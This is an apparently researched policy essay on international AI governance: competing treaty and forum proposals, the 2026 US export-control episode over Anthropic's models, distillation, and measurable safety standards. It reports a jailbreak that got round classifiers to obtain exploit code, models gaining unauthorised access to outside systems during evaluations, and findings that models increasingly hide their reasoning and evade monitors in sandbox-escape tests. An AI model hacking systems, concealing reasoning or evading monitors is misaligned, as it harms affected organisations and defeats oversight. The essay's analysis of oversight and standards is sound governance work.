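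Trager and colleagues had reservations about this model because, under the nuclear treaty, inspectors verify only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. The agency also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics may delay or prevent a response, and AI moves too fast for such delays. Under their own plan, a national regulator could act against a company at once, but only if it is willing to.

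The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement to stop dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The latter would presumably include research into ways of training powerful models on hardware too modest for inspectors to notice.

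Much of the draft concerns verification, including tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for, because the parties would not trust each other. People would keep their access to current, safe applications, so the agreement preserves access rather than granting it as a reward for signing. The two leading powers would sign because each feared the consequences of carrying on, and each would need proof that the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

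In 2023 Altman and colleagues argued against trying to stop superintelligence. They said that its benefits were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year and more people were attempting it, so a ban would need "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. Tracking chips is a partial answer to this objection, because large training runs need many chips and only a few suppliers make specialised ones. It is a weaker answer for a ban on research, which would require watching researchers as well as data centres, so the objection still has force there.

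### Research, advice and the United Nations

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible kinds of institution. A commission would help experts agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would promote access to the most advanced systems, and a safety project would bring leading researchers together to work on AI safety.

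Altman's July forum would combine the first three of these jobs. Ho and colleagues assign standards and access to separate institutions, so a country could in principle receive help from one while ignoring the other. Governments would have to link the two deliberately to make access conditional on meeting the standards. But an organisation that wants to spread useful technology to poor countries may not want to cut them off over a failed audit, and scientists who assess risks may find it harder to look impartial if their findings determine who gets a model.

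The United Nations has mostly kept to research and advice. Its High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the Secretary-General convened in 2023, published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The report recommended a scientific panel, regular talks between governments, an exchange for technical standards, and a fund to help countries that lack computing power and skills. The advisers considered an international AI agency with enforcement powers but did not recommend one at that stage.

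In August 2025 the General Assembly created two of the proposed bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss policy, with its first sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or order a government to do anything, and a country that ignores them loses only some influence over the discussion. They could still be useful to a more powerful organisation such as the IAIO. Trager and colleagues thought that research and scientific consensus bodies could supply the evidence for its standards.

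### The Shanghai organisation

China has gone further than the United States in setting up an intergovernmental body for AI. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony.

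Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), and by November there were 38 founding members. China was then the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

The RCC, an association of communications authorities from the former Soviet Union, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. WAICO also aims to widen access to AI technologies and services. None of this makes access depend on passing a safety inspection. According to the legal scholar Magliveras (2026), the treaty provides for only two organs, a Council that makes the decisions and a Secretariat. It does not include an inspectorate,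 though the Council could set one up later.

A US-led forum would promise governments the best American models in exchange for audits, while WAICO promises cooperation and support for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. A country might do both, joining WAICO for the technical help and buying American models for its hospitals and banks. But WAICO's offer would still make it easier for governments to refuse the forum's.

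### The plans compared

Four of the plans use access as an incentive, but they differ in what they offer access to. Trager and colleagues would use markets, chips and models. O'Keefe's and Amodei's plans would mainly use chips and a share in the benefits of AI, and Hassabis's would use the American market. OpenAI's 2023 plan relies on inspection and restrictions, and the draft superintelligence agreement relies on prohibition. The UN bodies offer research and advice, and WAICO offers technical cooperation. Ho and colleagues propose four institutions, including one for access and one for research. Altman's July plan is unusual in making the use of frontier models the main reward.

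| Plan | Whom it binds | What it requires | What those who refuse lose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Countries, and companies through national law | Minimum safety standards and the capacity to enforce them | Export markets; supplies of chips, models and other AI products | The IAIO checks countries; national regulators check companies |
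| *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe) | The United States and allies that join | Domestic regulation, shared benefits, joint action on outsiders | Chips and other inputs under export control | Mainly national regulators |
| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Member states; developers through national law | Coordinated safety rules, no AI-powered repression, mutual defence | Chips and chipmaking equipment | National authorities and outside testers |
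| US standards body (Hassabis) | Developers of frontier models, wherever based | Review before release, voluntary at first | The US market, once review is compulsory | The standards body, federal agencies and national laboratories |
| *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman and colleagues) | Projects above a capability or computing threshold | Inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment | No specific benefit | An international authority |
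| Draft superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Member states, led by the United States and China | Limits on training and a ban on dangerous research | No reward for joining; the plan relies on prohibition | The parties, through tracking of chips and other verification |
| Four institutions (Ho and colleagues) | Depends on the institution | Safety standards under one of the four | No common penalty | Possibly the governance organisation |
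| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Nothing binding | Some influence over the discussion | Nobody; the panel assesses evidence |
| WAICO | States that ratify its treaty | Cooperation on standards and compatible systems | The benefits of cooperation | No separate inspectorate |

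## Can access to a model be withheld in practice?

Altman's July plan works only if somebody can refuse a model to a country or company that breaks the rules. Less than three weeks before his article appeared, the United States had ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreigners. Anthropic complied within hours, but only by switching the models off for everyone.

### Choosing customers by name

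Anthropic was already restricting access to its most capable models. In April 2026 it had limited Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies and agencies use the model to find and fix security holes in their own software. The Next Web (2026) reports that the programme had roughly 200 member firms before the June order, including Apple and Google. Withholding access is easy on this scale because the developer knows each customer and can close one account without affecting the others.

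Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's release of a new model in two versions on 9 June. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. The public could use the model for most work but, if the safeguards held, not for attacks. A developer can divide access this way only on its own servers, since anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

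### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It imposed an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model, anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department threatened Anthropic with criminal charges if it disobeyed, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

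Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger, and later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service with a good enough jailbreak could get from Fable what Anthropic meant to reserve for Glasswing.

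The jailbreak itself seems a weak reason for the order. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, Chinese military intelligence could have got everything in the Amazon report from a Chinese model. The order may still have been a sensible precaution against a broader jailbreak that nobody had yet found.

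Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This let the government act quickly, but it also let one department cut off access worldwide without persuading any other.

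### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that selective enforcement was impractical because foreign and American users shared the same cloud service. An account may include a payment card and a rough location, but neither establishes citizenship. If a Canadian engineer in Texas logs in through her employer, her account looks much like those of her American colleagues.

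With more notice, Anthropic could have asked users for identity documents, though that would have imposed heavily on the public. A company that serves businesses could more easily have made each customer vouch for its staff. A forum that certified companies would avoid most of this difficulty, because it would need to know which company held an account, not the nationality of everyone using it.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that the same standard would therefore stop nearly all new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

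Anthropic had also given the government an earlier chance to object, since American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute were among those who tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to the company as saying the government had approved the release. If so, Fable passed an evaluation that its customers might reasonably have relied on, but they still lost access three days after the launch. A certificate under Altman's plan would need to protect customers better against such a loss.

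### How the models came back

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), an annex to his letter of 26 June named American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign employees could use the model too. Fable 5, whose customers were the general public, remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, even though it was the version with fewer safeguards, because its customers were few enough to list.

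Foreign institutions had to wait longer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, learned that it was no longer invited to Glasswing. Some other members kept their access, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Anthropic did not explain why, but these members may have been using the earlier version, which the order did not cover. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied defenders and safety institutes leaves the United States less prepared for a cross-border crisis.

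Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases, including those of future models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It promised government testers earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power to help with the tests. Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed widening access to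 Mythos.

Anthropic had to meet all these conditions. A German bank that used Fable could do nothing to get it back sooner, and it promised nothing in return when the service resumed. Altman's plan would require the bank and its government to meet the conditions. The June order shows that Washington can cut off access, but it is poor evidence on whether a customer would change its conduct to regain access.

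### Withholding a model before release

Withholding GPT-5.6 was easier for OpenAI because nobody outside the company relied on it yet. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

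OpenAI complied without a formal order, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Days later he proposed a forum that would certify customers. These positions are consistent if the forum applies published rules that any company in a member country can meet. If American officials could remove companies from the list of certified customers, his objection would apply to the forum too.

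The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that the government had given OpenAI a green light and that Altman did not say what changes OpenAI had made.

A staged release does far less damage than a recall because it doesn't stop any hospital's software from working. The developer can also admit customers one at a time instead of trying to work out which of its users are foreign. Conditional access might therefore work better as a head start, with certified companies getting each new model some weeks before everyone else. The executive order of June 2026 already provides for "trusted partners" to receive models early, though it doesn't tie early access to a foreign country's safety laws. Early access would be a smaller reward than the dependable supply Altman described, but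 the forum could deliver it more easily.

### Whether the law allows it

Commerce may have exceeded its powers in June. Export law covers the transfer of technology, and someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself held that using cloud software remotely was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown points out that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access. The bill suggests that at least some legislators think the department lacks that authority now.

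The government's best reply is probably that distillation lets a user extract a model's abilities through its answers, so access amounts to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States explicitly exclude that version. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

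The law is clearer about weights than about hosted models, because handing over weights probably counts as releasing a technology. The government therefore has its firmest authority over copies, which it can stop a developer from sending abroad but can't recall afterwards. This is awkward for anyone designing conditional access, because the government has the least certain authority over hosted models, which a developer can switch off in minutes.

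The Biden administration tried to write general rules. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights by tier. Close allies were in the top tier, China and other arms-embargoed countries were at the bottom, and most of the world was in between. Unlike the June letter, the rule was public and applied to every exporter, so a foreign government could look up its tier. But governments could plan around their tiers for only four months. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

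Kessler expects the government to write more rules about frontier releases. Until then, he told Congress, companies know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. That threat is credible to American developers, since Anthropic complied within hours with a letter whose legal basis was doubtful. But it gives foreign customers little certainty about what they would have to do to keep access.

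### Ways round a refusal

A country that loses access to American models can use open-weight ones, which Raschka, Epoch AI and Barry estimate are roughly three to seven months behind. Withholding access therefore delays most capabilities rather than denying them, though even a short delay could matter a great deal to a bank if attackers were using newer models than its defenders.

Running an open-weight model still takes chips, and the United States has more control over those. In November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round its chip restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another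 arms-embargoed country. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also generally need one. A chip shortage would hurt a national AI programme much more than a hospital that needs a single server.

Distillation gives a company some of the abilities of a stronger, closed model, and nobody can later withdraw them. The company puts many questions to the stronger model and trains its own on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. Closing their OpenAI account afterwards would not have removed what the Alibaba model had gained. However, distillation does not reproduce everything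 the stronger model can do, and the training still takes computing power.

American agencies believe that Chinese companies are distilling American models on a very large scale. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The advisory dates the campaigns to late 2024 and lists which American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy and counted millions of exchanges with American models.

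It is harder to establish how much the companies gained. One American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, effectively blocking access to American models would lengthen the short lag of open-weight models, but if the other two are right, it would make little difference. The Reuters documents show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but not how much it has narrowed the gap.

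A company that can't open an account may use somebody else's. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese campaigns in an April memo of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection. A reseller in a permitted country can relay questions and answers while appearing to the developer to be an ordinary customer. Developers can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but the buyer can look for another reseller. Developers should find it easier to catch a company collecting answers by the million than a government office asking a few hundred questions a day, but the advisory suggests that even the heavy users kept going for more than a year.

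Kratsios thought better detection would eventually erode the advantage of companies that rely on distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare, however, expects American countermeasures to make some difference but not to stop determined Chinese laboratories, and considers chip restrictions the stronger tool. Certification could help a little, because auditors would check who was using each account and a reseller could lose its certificate. But it would also give more companies abroad access that they could resell.

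Stolen weights would be worse, since the thief would have the whole model, without classifiers or an account that anyone could close. Insiders are one danger. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A thief would still need chips to run a stolen model and would receive no updates. The stolen model would be better than free open-weight models only until they caught up, which would take longer if it had been stolen before its release.

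### Who can be cut off, and for how long

Hosted access is easiest to take from customers who use it openly. The hospital software company has a contract, a known address and a product that stops working without the model. Like most established businesses, it would probably not rely on a reseller's account to keep its product running. A developer with time to prepare could therefore probably cut off nearly all the ordinary companies in a country. It would have much less success against a military intelligence service, which can pay intermediaries, hide its purpose and run an open-weight model on its own machines. The June order was meant to stop such services, but it mainly affected people who posed no such threat.

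A supplier can do little about copies already out of its hands except refuse the next version, which matters more the faster models improve.

The public lost access to Fable for 19 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Both restrictions ended once the developer had made changes that satisfied the government, and the developers had strong commercial reasons to make them quickly. Neither episode shows that Washington could withhold access for years when its own companies want to sell. A lasting refusal would keep a country with enough chips roughly three to seven months behind the public frontier, if recent lags persist. The country would fall further behind if chips were scarce, or if developers kept their best models unreleased for longer.

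## What would the standards require, and can compliance be measured?

Under Altman's plan, a supplier can withdraw access only after somebody finds that the customer broke a rule. A rule like "Use AI responsibly" could not support such a finding, because two honest auditors might disagree about whether a hospital had complied. A workable standard specifies an act, a deadline or a test result that an outsider can check. Such standards are easier to write for companies that use frontier models than for companies that build them, but nearly all the work so far has gone into rules for builders.

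### Rules for builders and rules for users

A frontier model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI’s ‘bad things’*). Standards for developers therefore have to apply before a model goes on sale. They cover testing for dangerous abilities, protecting the weights against theft, and monitoring what the model does inside the company. They may also set conditions under which a developer must slow down or stop, which would be a far greater burden than filling in reports.

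A company that only uses a model has more familiar duties, similar to the rules that companies handling medical or financial records already follow. It has to know who its customers are, watch for misuse, and keep outsiders out of its account and any systems the model can operate. The hospital software company might have to confirm each user's identity before the first login, keep a record of every session for six months, and cancel a departing employee's password within a day. An auditor could pick fifty former employees from the payroll and check when each one lost access.

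These rules require precautions, but a company could follow all of them and still employ someone who gets attack code from the model by asking for it in harmless-looking pieces. A forum that withdrew a certificate after any misuse would punish careful companies for bad luck. It would do better to check whether the company had kept the records and acted on the warnings in them.

Altman's bargain needs both sets of rules, but existing work mostly neglects the rules for users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* follows a model from research through internal use to public release, and makes protection against misuse the developer's job at the last stage. In September, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory requirements that would apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. He did endorse a California bill that would require gene-synthesis companies to follow federal screening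 standards, making it harder for someone who got a dangerous design from a model to order the DNA. But that bill covers only one industry whose services people might misuse with AI's help, not AI companies' customers in general.

This is a serious gap in the July plan. Most of the countries that might want guaranteed access have no frontier developer, so rules on training and model security would not apply to their companies. The forum would have to write the user standards almost from scratch.

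### Three technical areas

OpenAI's 21 September paper, which proposed standards without legal force, mainly concerns builders. Constantin lists three areas the standards could cover: how much research AI systems do on their own, when a human must review that research, and how companies classify and report incidents. All three follow from OpenAI's worry about recursive self-improvement. The company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but warned that if it were done carelessly, it could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understood.

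A standard for the first area would measure a company's progress towards automated research and how much of it the company does. OpenAI already measures this for itself. According to Fortune (2026), it announced in September that it had achieved an "automated research intern", a model that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

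That spread makes a single figure easy to manipulate. A company that wanted to look less automated could count more of the tasks at which its agents fail, and its staff also decide which tasks to give the agents. A common standard would have to specify the tasks. For example, it could require a developer to test each new model on 200 research tasks supplied by a national testing institute and report the share the model completed without help, all within 30 days of first using the model internally. Compliance could then be measured by whether the developer filed the result on time. The institute would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them often, since a model that had trained on them would score too well.

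The second area is human oversight, in particular which automated processes should trigger an immediate review. A precise rule might forbid any AI system from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power until a named researcher had approved it in writing. An auditor could compare the time of each approval with the time the run started, and any run that started before its approval would be a breach. It would be harder for the auditor to tell whether the researcher had understood the plan before signing. As AI systems propose more experiments, even a conscientious reviewer will have less time for each, so oversight may get worse even if every run is approved before it starts.

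The third area, incidents, is the most pressing because several have already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI cited the break-in in its paper as a preview of the dangers of careless self-improvement, though not a direct result of it. Common severity levels would let a regulator in Japan compare such a case with one in California. They would also distinguish a company that reported five break-ins from one that reported five minor surprises.

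Lehane has proposed a rule that is almost testable. A developer would have to give the affected party prompt written notice if its model, during development or evaluation, bypassed another organisation's security controls without permission and "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. "Within 72 hours of discovering it" would be easier to enforce than "prompt", and the standard would have to say what counts as material. The Institute for Security and Technology raises the same problem with OpenAI's federal blueprint, whose enforceability depends on undefined terms such as "critical safety incident".

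On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases where a model pursues an objective in ways its developers did not intend. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. A rival with no reports might have safer models, or it might not have looked for misalignment. Regulators should therefore penalise late or missing reports but not hold a high count against a company, or companies will learn to look less.

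OpenAI wanted CAISI, the American testing centre, to play a leading role in turning these ideas into standards. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that the Trump administration is unlikely to be able to produce a good safety standard soon, partly because it has so few technical experts. Writing 200 good research tasks, and replacing them as models improve, would be a lot of work for an office with a budget of $10 million a year.

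### Laws, codes and promises

Some standards for model builders are already law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The framework must include a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, and developers must report any loss of control of a model, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. OpenAI backed the law in August and asked California to extend it to cover the monitoring of models during development.

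New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As in California, they must publish safety frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, 12 days less than California allows. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is a small sum for a company of that size, though the publicity might hurt more. The largest companies will probably work to the shorter deadline everywhere.

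Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits matter because these laws let each developer write much of its own framework. An outsider can check whether a developer keeps its commitments, but a developer that commits to little can comply easily.

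The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CIO Dive, it makes developers responsible for reducing the risk of harm from their systems and requires technical documentation for EU officials to review. A company that declines to sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. Several American developers have signed, so they already accept a foreign standard as a condition of access to a large market.

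The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and stop it from hacking into systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

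An auditor could easily verify that a board committee exists and has met. It would be harder to verify that something is "robust", because the accord leaves companies and their auditors to decide what that means. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord does not cover the best open-weight models. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

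Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The founders have not explained how it would enforce any of this. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* puts the launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight. Federal law backs the brokerage regulator they are using as a model, and brokers generally cannot do business with the public without joining it, whereas a laboratory could leave the new authority if it disliked the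 rules.

International standards often state goals in general terms, so two assessors may test for the same goal differently. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found under the Linux Foundation, will write open specifications that turn those goals into criteria an assessor can apply, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The specifications are meant to cover infrastructure and applications as well as models, which makes Appia the most promising of these efforts for companies that use AI. If one firm supplies a model, a second hosts it and a third builds the hospital software, each could pass on evidence that its own part conforms. Appia's specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

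| Instrument | What it requires of companies | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Measures to reduce risk; technical documentation for EU officials | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
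| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Joint Commitment with the White House | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Tests before release and incident reports, with certified auditors | Enforcement undecided |
| Appia Foundation | Nothing directly; it writes criteria for assessors | Only if a law or contract adopts them |

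None of these sets a common, measurable level of danger at which every developer would have to stop. OpenAI has begun to sketch one. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

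In November Altman and Brockman proposed limits that laboratories could pass only after proving their safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, notes that OpenAI would judge whether a model had reached a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Perplexity gives a definite number, but it measures general ability, and two models with the same score may differ in how dangerous they are. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI left open what a developer would have to do to pass it. A joint slowdown might break American competition law, and *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that AI executives think it would need the government's consent.

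### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

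At that pace, any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. If a standard required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 100 hours, public models would pass that threshold in about seven months, since going from 27 hours to 100 takes just under two doublings. That is probably sooner than an international body could agree to revise the standard.

The tests also become slower and more expensive to build. Timing people on a 100-hour task takes each of them two and a half working weeks, and a reliable average needs several people on each of many tasks. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score. A program can check whether code runs, but judging a research plan takes an expert, and experts disagree. The work that matters most for recursive self-improvement, such as choosing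 which experiment to run, is often hard to score for the same reason.

### Why models are getting harder to monitor

Monitoring has so far depended heavily on the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this text and may catch a plan to cheat before the model acts on it. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had introduced monitoring of everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning.

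*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that this evidence is getting less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (environments meant to isolate a program) while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

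The trend will be hard to reverse if it comes from general progress in AI. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers are unlikely to give up those improvements voluntarily. A standard that required a company to monitor all written reasoning would be easy to audit, but the company might comply fully while each new model revealed less of its reasoning.

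The institute's test measured whether models could escape when told to. It provides much less evidence about how often they would try without instructions, which matters most for a safety standard.

### Why a failed test says more than a passed one

One sandbox escape is enough to show that a model can break out, but 100 clean runs don't rule it out. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 independent runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below one in a thousand. A model that answers a million requests a day would still misbehave about 1,000 times a day at a rate of one in a thousand.

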